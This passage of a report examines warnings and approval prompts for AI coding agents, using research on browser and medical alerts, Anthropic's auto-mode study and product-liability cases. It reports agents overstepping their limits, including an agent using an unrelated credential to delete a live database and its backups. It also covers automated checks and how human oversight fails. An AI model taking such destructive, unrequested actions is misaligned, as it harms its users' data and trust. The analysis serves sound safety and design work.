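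Wogalter and colleagues recommend four parts for a warning: a signal word such as "Danger", the hazard, the consequence of ignoring it, and an instruction for avoiding it. They also recommend explicit wording, such as "Severe lung injury can result" instead of "You could be injured". The signal word should attract attention, the hazard should help people understand what could go wrong, the consequence should give them a reason to care, and the instruction should save them from working out what to do.

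In the studies that Wogalter and colleagues reviewed, people who saw more explicit warnings judged the danger to be greater, understood it better and intended to be more careful. In some studies, they were also more likely to use protective equipment. Much of this evidence concerns judgements and intentions, which take no effort. The review also lists results without pooling them, so it supports making warnings specific but doesn't estimate how much difference that makes.

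Data from real browsing suggest that people use specific information when they see it before they decide, although this wasn't a controlled experiment. Chrome explained the type of SSL error in the main text of its warning, and its users continued past 81.8 percent of warnings about an unknown certificate issuer but only 57.4 percent of warnings about an expired certificate. Firefox gave the type of error only in the final confirmation box, and its users continued past 87.1 and 80.7 percent of these warnings respectively.

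People rarely seek out more information about a warning. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6 percent of SSL warnings, and they recorded no clicks on Firefox's "Technical Details". Customers may therefore miss the failure rate if a vendor puts a general caution in its product announcement and the rate in a separate article, as Anthropic did with auto mode. An administrator responsible for a company's systems may be more diligent than someone trying to open a web page, but a vendor would be unwise to count on it.

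Even specific text in the right place can go unread. Early Android phones displayed a list of everything an app would have permission to do before the user installed it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25 others, who installed apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, 4 of the 24 people with usable results (17 percent) looked, and another 10 didn't know that the list existed.

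The researchers also asked each survey respondent three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only 8 of 302 people answered all three correctly. The permission closest to a destructive action was labelled "Modify/delete SD card contents", referring to the phone's removable storage. Only 14 of the 92 people asked about it answered correctly. The marking was strict, since a correct answer had to include both things the permission allowed (reading other apps' files and changing them) and nothing else. Even so, only 42 percent recognised that the app could change other apps' files.

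The label named an action and a target, so it was more specific than "may make mistakes". But it left out how far the permission extended, and PocketOS didn't know this about its token either.

Headings caused confusion too. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", which was in much larger type than the description. Thirty-two percent of people thought the permission let the app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 35 percent who knew it let the app place calls.

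Android's list did help some people. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. In a company, one such person might be enough to protect everyone else, if that person sets up the agent.

### Obeying without understanding

Google tried to fix Chrome's SSL warning by following the advice in the research. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues removed the technical terms, shortened the text and gave examples of what an attacker might steal: "passwords, messages, or credit cards". To favour the safe choice, they made the button for leaving the site bright blue and put the link for continuing in plain grey text that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced".

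The researchers tested the text and the design in Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings in each group. Users obeyed 30.9 percent of the old warnings, 32.1 percent of those with the new text in the old design, and 58.3 percent of those with both the new text and the new design. The difference between the first two is small enough to be chance. When Google released the new text and design to the public, the share of warnings users obeyed rose from 37 to 62 percent, and it was still 61 percent several months later.

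Comprehension improved much less. In a separate survey, the researchers asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked a hacker reading the email (correct) or the computer getting malware. The share who answered correctly rose from 37.7 percent to 49.2 percent, about the 50 percent that guessing would produce. When asked which information was at risk on a bank's website, 18 percent chose bank statements with either version of the text. Most people chose "All of the above".

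This result doesn't prove that specific wording is pointless. Felt and colleagues found that the advice to be brief and simple conflicted with the advice to be specific, and they mostly chose brevity. They also didn't test the old text in the new design, so the new wording may have helped in combination with the buttons. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* describes a redesign of Firefox's warnings that met separate goals for comprehension and adherence, so the two can improve together. But Google's experiment shows that a warning can change what people do while leaving most of them confused about the danger. Egelman and colleagues had also found that about a third of the people who obeyed their warnings and left the fake sites thought leaving would cancel their real orders.

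A browser warning may work even if people obey it without understanding it, because leaving the site is nearly always the safe choice. Similarly, when customers create a credential, Railway could preselect its narrowest token and put the account-wide one behind "Advanced", which would protect customers who never read the page. Approval prompts are harder, because refusing a command may block work that the customer wants, while allowing it may destroy a database. Highlighting one button can't show which answer is right, so the person has to understand that particular command.

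### What experiments with agents add

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how people decide what an agent may do with their data. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data, such as a passport number or a meeting time, with a tool that would carry out a task. Participants could allow or refuse the sharing, either once or always. In 5 of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't require.

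Every question came with a warning to be careful because the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. Still, 97 percent of participants shared unnecessary data at least once. They shared it about 78 percent of the time when they wrongly believed the task required it, and 38 percent of the time when they recognized that it didn't. The warning was general, so participants still had to spot which requests were errors.

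Participants were also more cautious when they could see that something valuable was involved. They chose "always share" for 55.6 percent of requests about entertainment but 22.2 percent of those about finance. Within travel, they gave an agent standing permission to use their calendar 43.9 percent of the time, but to use a cloud drive that held documents such as passport scans 17.8 percent of the time.

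Wu and colleagues had no comparison group without the warning, so their study can't show whether the warning had any effect. The data were also imaginary, and sharing data is a different risk from deleting it. A command can make the stakes much less clear than "share your passport" does.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) changes the choices users are given instead of adding a warning. Many agents let a user allow a tool once or always, and "always" covers anything the tool can do. The researchers built ConLeash, a program that offers narrower permissions. For example, if an agent wants to search a folder for prices, the user can allow searches in that folder from then on. If the agent later tries to search the user's whole home directory, ConLeash asks again.

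Sixteen people tried ConLeash and ordinary permission prompts on tasks that involved files, commands and messages. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with the ordinary prompts. The higher rate is less worrying because ConLeash's permissions were limited to a narrower scope, which the software enforced. Participants also felt more confident about what they had allowed with ConLeash, giving a median rating of 5 out of 5 compared with 3, and 15 of the 16 preferred it.

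The study is small, and participants who felt informed may not have been, since only 3 of the 16 said beforehand that they read permission prompts carefully. That also makes the result useful, because the options stated the scope ("this folder"), so people saw the most important fact while choosing an answer, even if they skipped the explanation above it. Vague wording was also a problem in the rules that participants wrote for the agent. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48, and the other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret.

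*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests what a specific agent warning should cover. In its interviews and survey, software practitioners said they cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. They also understood agents mainly through what they could see, so they would miss something like a token in an unrelated file.

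Researchers have also begun to vary the approval screen. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 actions proposed by an agent, using one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces contained the same facts, but one listed the agent's earlier actions by time and the other linked them to their combined consequences. Comparing these two isolates the effect of organising information from the effect of adding it, although with 20 people per interface only fairly large differences would be detectable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) kept the descriptions of 18 actions the same for everyone and varied which actions led to a prompt. Neither design compares a general caution with a specific warning about the same destructive action, the test a vendor would most need before choosing its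 wording.

### Rewriting a warning for PocketOS

"The agent may make mistakes" is true, but PocketOS could have done very little with it. Suppose instead that the agent's software had looked for stored credentials when someone opened the project, and had paused setup when it found one. The screen could have read as follows (the file name is invented):

> **Warning:** This agent can use the Railway key in domains.env, even for tasks that don't need it. The key can delete your live database and its backups within seconds, and you may not get them back. Block the agent from using this key before you start.

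Below the text would be a large button, "Block this key", and a plainer link, "Continue without blocking".

| Vague version | Rewritten version | Stage it serves |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the documentation | A screen that pauses setup | Attention |
| "Mistakes" | Using a named key for tasks that don't need it | Comprehension |
| Nothing the reader can check | The name of the file that holds the key | Belief |
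| No consequence | Loss of the live database and its backups, perhaps for good | Motivation |
| No instruction | One button that blocks the key | Action |

Cursor could have written the first sentence on its own, but the second also required facts from Railway. Without them, Cursor could have warned only that the key might allow deletions. That warning is weaker, but it still gives the engineer something to check.

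The rewritten warning could fail too. If the software flagged every harmless key it found, engineers would soon learn to distrust it, as people did with SSL warnings. Google's experience suggests that the button might do more good than the three sentences above it, so the button has to enforce the block. An engineer who presses "Block this key" without reading anything else should still stop the agent from using the key.

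## What happens to approval prompts when they keep coming?

Customers see an approval prompt at a good moment, just before the command runs. The weakness is that an agent can prompt them hundreds of times in one session. Someone who has allowed fifty commands without trouble will probably allow the fifty-first, and there are two explanations for this.

One effect is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning as it is repeated. The usual explanation is that the brain forms a mental model of a warning the first time it appears. When something similar appears, the brain unconsciously compares it with the model, then relies on the model instead of taking in the new warning. This can happen even to people who believe the warnings matter.

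The other is a reasoned judgement that prompts are usually harmless. A person notices the prompt, knows what it is for and decides that it isn't worth reading. That can be the right decision. Reading a prompt is worth the time only if

chance that the command is dangerous × chance that reading reveals the danger × size of the loss > cost of reading

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, that an engineer who reads a dangerous prompt notices the danger half the time, and that reading each prompt takes half a minute of the engineer's time, worth about $1. Reading is then worthwhile only when the possible loss is more than $20,000. With these invented numbers, the engineer could sensibly skip the prompts if the agent can damage only a test copy, but should read them all if it can reach the company's only customer database.

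A vendor can use facts to influence an engineer's judgement about whether a prompt is worth reading. An engineer who learns that the agent can reach the live database has more reason to read the prompt, because the possible loss is greater. Habituation is harder to correct with facts, because a habituated person may not take in what the vendor adds to the prompt. The vendor would have to change how the prompt looks or show it less often.

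### Habituation in the brain and on the phone

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured habituation directly by scanning the brains of 15 people and tracking their eyes once a day for five days. Each day, participants saw 40 computer security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied, with a symbol, a red background, or an animation that made the warning jiggle or grow.

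Activity in the parts of the brain that process images fell as the warnings were repeated. Participants' eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined overall. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that varied.

To study warnings in a more natural setting than a scanner, the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment. They secretly built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it each weekday on their own Android phones. Before each installation, the store listed what the app would have permission to do. Students had strict instructions to reject any app with one of four risky permissions, such as "Delete your photos". They had to pass a quiz on the four permissions and could lose course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps. The results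 cover 102 students, who saw about five permission warnings a day.

| Appearance of the warning | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Varied each time | 87% | 76% |

These students knew the rule and had a reason to follow it. At the end, they still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, so they hadn't come to think of them as harmless. Both groups faced the same permissions and penalty, so a reasoned judgement would have affected them about equally. The 21-point gap between them is therefore good evidence of habituation. The 11-point fall in the other group may have further causes, such as boredom or finding that nothing bad happened after installing a risky app.

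A vendor could copy the varied warnings, but people saw only five of those a day, and an agent may ask for approval hundreds of times in a session. Nobody knows how long the novelty would last at that pace. It would make more sense to keep the unusual designs for commands that software has identified as destructive, though the vendor would then need software good enough to recognise them.

### Doctors and repeated alerts

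Clinicians ignore most of the alerts they get from medical record systems, even though they are professionally trained and know that a missed alert could harm a patient. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. Each year, the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening, and accepted about a fifth of them. They also received about 1,000 alerts a year about drug interactions and allergies, and accepted almost none.

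Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30 percent drop in their likelihood of accepting any given one. If that pattern holds across the range, a clinician who gets four reminders per visit is about a third as likely to accept each one as a clinician who gets one (0.7³ = 0.34). Repeated reminders were also associated with lower acceptance. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

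Ancker and colleagues tested separately for habituation and did not find it. If clinicians were habituating, they should have accepted a new reminder often at first and less often as the months passed. Only one of the six new reminders with enough data followed that pattern. It was for flu vaccines, and the researchers think patients seen later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. They concluded that clinicians had too many uninformative alerts to sort through while doing complex work, and ignoring alerts for that reason is closer to a reasoned judgement than to habituation.

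Six reminders are not many, and other research did find a decline over time. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), Embi and Leonard followed 178 physicians whose software prompted them to refer patients to a clinical trial. The physicians' response rate fell from about 50 percent to about 35 percent over 36 weeks. So professionals probably do habituate, but the decline was gradual, and the volume of useless alerts may matter more. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". Making the alerts a brighter colour would probably not persuade that clinician to rely on them.

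### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The largest experiment on agents' approval prompts comes from a vendor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which an outside research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

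The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent). Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, its automated check, which blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

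In this experiment, having a person review whatever the software check allowed would have raised the total share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 percent (6 of 116) of those it allowed, which were the ones that needed a second reviewer. The commands the check missed were probably less obviously dangerous to people too.

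Testers also did worse as their sessions went on. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. Habituation could explain this decline, but so could tiredness or growing trust in the agent. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose when to make the swap at random, so the testers tested after 50 prompts may have been different people from those tested early, or doing different work.

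But habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83 percent of testers approved the command even early in the session. Some may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in their own work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have seen no reason to refuse it.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because none of the files belonged to them and a sensible person might allow almost anything in an environment that exists only for a test. People guarding their own company's database would probably do better than 13.6 percent. On the other hand, these testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The setting is a much bigger source of doubt than the sample size, since the 95 percent confidence interval is fairly narrow, at roughly 12 to 16 percent.

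Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It was about to make auto mode the default for most individual and team customers, and it advertises that teams using auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. Anthropic doesn't list the dangerous commands or say who chose them, and "clearly dangerous" commands may be especially easy for an automated check to catch. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands in this study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. In Anthropic's earlier test on real overreaching actions, the check missed 17 percent, compared with 11 percent here.

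Still, the low human score is believable, because researchers with no commercial interest have found something similar. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that frequent confirmations don't make people behave safely. He also points out that the check let 11 percent of the commands through, and he prefers to run agents without access to anything they could seriously harm.

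Anthropic's data from real use point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. In 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 percent. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions.

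### How people use prompts in their own work

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't prove that nobody reads the prompts, though it is often taken as proof. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if 97 percent of the commands were harmless. Only a test with a known dangerous command, like the one above, can show how many bad commands people catch.

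Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before starting it. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests, so they don't approve everything the agent shows them. Comparing the two rates isn't a fair test of attention, because users can reject a plan over a matter of taste, while there is usually little to dislike about a request to list some files. But users can't object to the details of a plan unless they have read some of it.

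Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed every shell command, and that another 43 percent had rules for programs such as Python. A rule that allows Python permits nearly as much as one that allows everything, because a Python script can delete files. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

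Habituation only partly explains this, because these users chose to remove the prompts, which they found too burdensome. Probably few of them knew how much a Python rule allowed. A vendor could tell them as they add the rule, with a line such as "This lets the agent run any script, including one that deletes files". They would see the warning once, while making a decision that affects every later session.

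Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have by default used auto mode, which runs an automated check instead of asking the user to approve each action. Auto mode sets aside the broadest permission rules, including those for Python, so that they can't bypass the check. It returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. People are more likely to pay attention to these prompts because they are rare and appear when the agent has repeatedly tried something risky. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The catch rate of 13.6 percent doesn't necessarily undermine that advice, because someone checking one planned change to a live database is in a very different position from someone clicking through the sixtieth prompt of a test session.

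### Why rules set in advance blocked less

Letting people decide once in advance might solve the problem of repeated prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

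Each participant used one of three designs. One group approved or refused each action themselves. A second group had a model that allowed some actions and asked the participant about the rest, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

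| Design | Participants | Average prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Model decides or asks | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. Their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action, after adjustment for the order and type of action. It was also about 15 points lower than the model-review group's, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

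Most of the rules only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When an "ask" rule led to a prompt, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at the time, and the other 15 went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

Habituation doesn't explain this result well. The rule-writers saw far fewer prompts than the people asked to approve every action, so they should have been more attentive, yet they approved a larger share of the overreach. Self-selection explains some of their approval rate, because those who had chosen "never" for an action didn't see prompts for it, which left more permissive participants to answer them. But it can't explain why the rule-writers blocked less overall, since that total includes the actions their "never" rules stopped.

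Yan couldn't determine why the rule-writers said yes more often. They may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with safety, or taken a prompt as a sign that the action fell within them. Yan does offer an account of why people might have a preference but not commit to it. They were setting a rule for cases they hadn't seen, and one category could cover both useful and unwanted actions, so "ask" seemed the careful choice. But all the actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

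Deletion followed the same pattern. Twenty-nine of the 35 rule-writers set deletions to "ask". When the assistant then tried to delete the timesheet, 17 of those 29 approved it (59 percent), compared with 12 of the 34 people who were prompted for every action (35 percent).

Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so neither vendors nor customers can treat a customer's sense of control as evidence that a vendor's permission settings protect the customer.

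Participants in the study had no real money or files at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes, so it couldn't capture the effects of months of use. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the original participants gave a similar result. Requiring approval for every action did best in this short session, but it is also the design most likely to get worse with repetition.

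### What software practitioners say they do

Programmers might be expected to be more careful than Yan's participants. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer about their habits.

| Reported habit or attitude | Share of 107 respondents |
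|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Are less likely to allow file deletion than other actions | 69.2% |
| Would never allow deletion | 23.4% |

Nearly half of respondents say they read requests carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous one. The two groups are different, and people can read a command carefully without understanding it, but they also tend to overstate how attentive they are. A third of respondents admit they have become less careful, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

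The interviews suggest that both habituation and judgement affect how people respond to repeated approval prompts. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar things. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent. A third was often too rushed to think much about the requests.

The stricter attitude to deletion is encouraging and fits the stakes. One interviewee asks the agent for the reason for a deletion and, if it is good, prefers to delete the item personally. But people can only be strict about deletions they recognise, and some of the prompts in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected didn't show what the command would do. A prompt that stated the effect ("deletes 340 files, no backup found") would let these practitioners apply their existing caution. Salerno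 and colleagues similarly recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how.

Knowing about the danger in general doesn't seem to be enough to make people read approval prompts carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. Hearing about incidents may not have caused this, because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more actions. Still, the survey gives vendors little reason to expect a general notice about past incidents to make customers read each prompt.

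### Fewer and larger decisions

Approval prompts can work when people have attention to spare and the right facts in front of them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, volunteers judged a set of actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. They approved 55 percent of the forbidden actions with a conventional prompt, and 24 percent with a prompt that showed the restriction, the exact action and its combined effect with earlier steps. Most of the improvement came from the added information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference from a plain chronological log was small enough to be due to chance.

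Every second request was a bad one, so these volunteers had no reason to stop paying attention. In normal use, dangerous requests are rare, and reading most prompts takes much more effort than it is worth. The median decision with the most informative prompt took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the conventional one. At that speed, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours. A vendor that makes its prompts more informative therefore also has to show fewer of them, or customers will switch them off.

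Software can do much of the filtering. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. If an agent took 200 ordinary actions in a session and the software asked a person only about those it blocked, that person would see about one unnecessary prompt instead of 200. Some experienced users want something like this. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 of them, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, while another 2 wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

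People would probably examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones. Attention recovers after a break, clinicians accept more reminders when they get fewer, and Claude Code users often reject plans. But none of these studies compared how people respond to the same destructive action as a line in a plan and as one prompt among many. Customers could also miss a deletion in the ninth step of a long plan, and they might habituate to plans too if an agent produced one every few minutes.

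An approval prompt is best suited to disclosing what a single command will destroy, in which system, and whether anyone can restore it. It is a poor place to explain how often the agent overreaches or what its credentials allow, because the person answering wants to get on with the task and may have no authority to change the credentials. A vendor that first discloses those facts in the prompt has told the customer too late, even if the recorded click later helps the vendor argue that the customer agreed.

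Approving a plan at the start has a different weakness, because it covers only actions planned in advance. PocketOS's agent began a deletion in the middle of a routine task, so no plan would have included it. Software would have had to intercept the request and either block it or ask an engineer to approve it. The engineer would have been more likely to read that prompt if they had seen few others that day.

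## When do courts find a product warning adequate?

For decades, American courts have decided what manufacturers must tell people about dangerous products such as saws, drugs and gas cylinders. They judge a warning after an injury, by whether it was reasonable rather than by what share of people obeyed it. None of the leading cases involved an AI agent, and lawyers dispute whether software counts as a product and whether lost data counts as a harm under these rules. The rules may therefore not apply to PocketOS, and this report uses them only as an analogy.

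### The rules in the Restatements

State judges made most of this law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises it in its Restatements, which are not binding until a court adopts them. Courts still cite both the Second Restatement (1965) and the Third (1998), although the two conflict on an important point.

| Provision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Second Restatement, section 388 | A supplier must take reasonable care to warn of a danger it knows or has reason to know about, if it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger |
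| Second Restatement, section 402A, comment j | A seller that gives a warning may assume people will read and heed it, and a product that is safe if they do is not defective |
| Third Restatement, section 2(c) | A product is defective if reasonable warnings or instructions could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence makes it not reasonably safe |
| Third Restatement, section 2, comment j | A seller generally need not warn of obvious or widely known risks |
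| Third Restatement, section 2, comment l | Where a safer design is reasonable, a seller must adopt it and may not rely on a warning that leaves a significant risk |
| Third Restatement, section 10 | A seller must warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would |

Under section 388, an agent vendor might argue that it had no reason to know of the danger, because nobody would have predicted that an agent would respond to a credential mismatch by finding a token in an unrelated file and deleting a volume. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) argues that courts should ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, because developers chose designs whose behaviour is hard to predict. This proposal covers only negligence claims for personal injury, and foreseeability works differently in product liability claims about warnings. Even without it, the vendor's argument would be weak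 for PocketOS's loss, because Replit's agent had deleted a live database nine months earlier and Anthropic had documented "overeager" behaviour in the model that PocketOS's agent ran on.

### Obvious dangers and safer alternatives

A vendor could instead argue that the danger was too obvious to need a warning. Telling people what they already know won't prevent injuries, and the Massachusetts Appeals Court said in *Bell v. Wysong & Miles Co* (1988), quoting an earlier case, that the duty to warn is not "a mindless ritual".

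The best-known answer to this defence comes from a case about a meat grinder. In 1993, a grinder severely injured the hand of Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who had recently immigrated to the United States and had worked at a supermarket for a week. The manufacturer, Hobart, had sold the machine with a safety guard, but someone removed the guard while Liriano's employer owned the machine. The machine had no warning to use it only with the guard attached. A jury found that Hobart should have warned Liriano, and Hobart appealed, arguing that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous.

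In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied New York law and upheld the verdict without deciding whether the danger was obvious. The court reasoned that a warning can tell people about a safer alternative as well as a danger. Drivers who can see a mountain already know the road is steep, but they may change their route if a sign points to a flatter detour. Similarly, workers who know that a grinder can take off a hand may not know that guards exist or that they can ask for one.

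Judge Newman agreed with the result but doubted the comparison, because a driver can take a detour immediately, while a supermarket employee may not be able to insist on a different machine. Later rulings have differed. In a 2009 decision published by New York Courts, the judges accepted that the danger of a spinning saw might be obvious, but gave weight to the plaintiff's inexperience and her not knowing that the guard was missing. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* (2024) describes a later case in which the same federal court rejected a claim because the user should have understood the danger from common sense and observation.

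PocketOS has the better argument about whether the danger was obvious to it, since Railway itself admits that its token page was unclear. Cursor and Railway could say that any software company knows that agents make mistakes and that a live token can do damage. PocketOS could reply that it knew this in general, but not that a token it had created for web domains could delete its database and backups. Even if a court thought the danger obvious, the vendors could still have a duty under *Liriano* to describe a safer way to work, such as keeping tokens off the agent's machine or blocking the agent from reading the files that contain them.

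Even if PocketOS won on this point, it might recover little. The first jury in *Liriano* assigned 5 percent of the liability to Hobart and 95 percent to the employer, and a second jury found Liriano himself one-third at fault. PocketOS would resemble both the worker and the employer, because it suffered the loss and also ran the workplace. If a jury put 95 percent of the fault on PocketOS, the company would recover at most 5 percent of its damages. It might recover nothing, because some states bar claims by anyone more than half at fault, and a minority bar claims by anyone even partly at fault (Tschider 2024, *Humans Outside the Loop*).

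### How specific a warning has to be

In 1973 Carole MacDonald began taking birth control pills made by Ortho. The dispenser carried a warning of "abnormal blood clotting which can be fatal", and a booklet mentioned damage to vital organs such as the brain, but neither included the word "stroke". Three years later, MacDonald had a stroke that destroyed about a fifth of her brain tissue. She testified that she would not have taken the pills if she had known of the risk.

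In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (Abrams, 1985), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a jury could find a warning inadequate even if it complied with federal labelling rules. The warning mentioned death but did not use the word "stroke". The jury might have concluded that ordinary readers would not understand the risk without that word. It might also have thought that mentioning death did not make up for the omission, because some people would consider permanent disability worse.

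Judges in two other cases refused to require more detailed warnings. Wilson Hood took the blade guards off his new Ryobi saw because they stopped it from cutting through a thick piece of wood. He kept working without them, and about twenty minutes later the blade flew off, cut off part of his thumb and injured his leg. The saw and its manual carried at least seven warnings against using it without the guards. Hood had read most of them but thought the guards only kept fingers and clothing away from the blade. He argued that Ryobi should have warned that the blade could come off.

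In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation*, Wilkinson (1999) ruled that the warnings for a Ryobi saw were adequate under Maryland law, which does not require "an encyclopedic warning". If manufacturers had to list every possible accident, he wrote, their labels would become "too prolix to read and too technical to understand". Ryobi said it had sold thousands of these saws, and Hood could identify only one similar accident, about fifteen years earlier.

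Eugene Cotton, a construction worker, was tending propane heaters on a building site when gas from used cylinders caught fire and burned him. Investigators found the valves open on 35 cylinders that still contained some gas. The labels said "flammable", but Cotton argued that they should also have said that propane could explode, that users should close the valves and ventilate the area, and that gas could escape from cylinders that seemed empty. Williams (1988), in *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products Company*, answered that an extra warning seems to have no drawback only in hindsight, when everyone knows which accident happened. Each new item takes some of the reader's attention and "dilutes the punch of every other item". A fair comparison would have to include every other item of equal value, not just the ones relevant to Cotton's accident.

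Rheingold and Feinglass, who defend the traditional duty to warn, dispute that more detail has this drawback. They argue that "information overload" is hard to measure, that adding a warning costs very little and that juries can judge the result. Experiments with browser warnings give some support to Williams and Wilkinson, since Felt and colleagues found that the advice to be brief conflicted with the advice to be specific. But the experiments don't show how much detail is too much, and the judges had no measurements of their own.

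Hood could have avoided injury by following one simple instruction, whether or not he knew how the blade might hurt him. No comparable instruction would have made the pills safe for MacDonald, so she needed to know what could happen in order to decide whether to take them. The judges do not draw this distinction, but it helps reconcile the two results.

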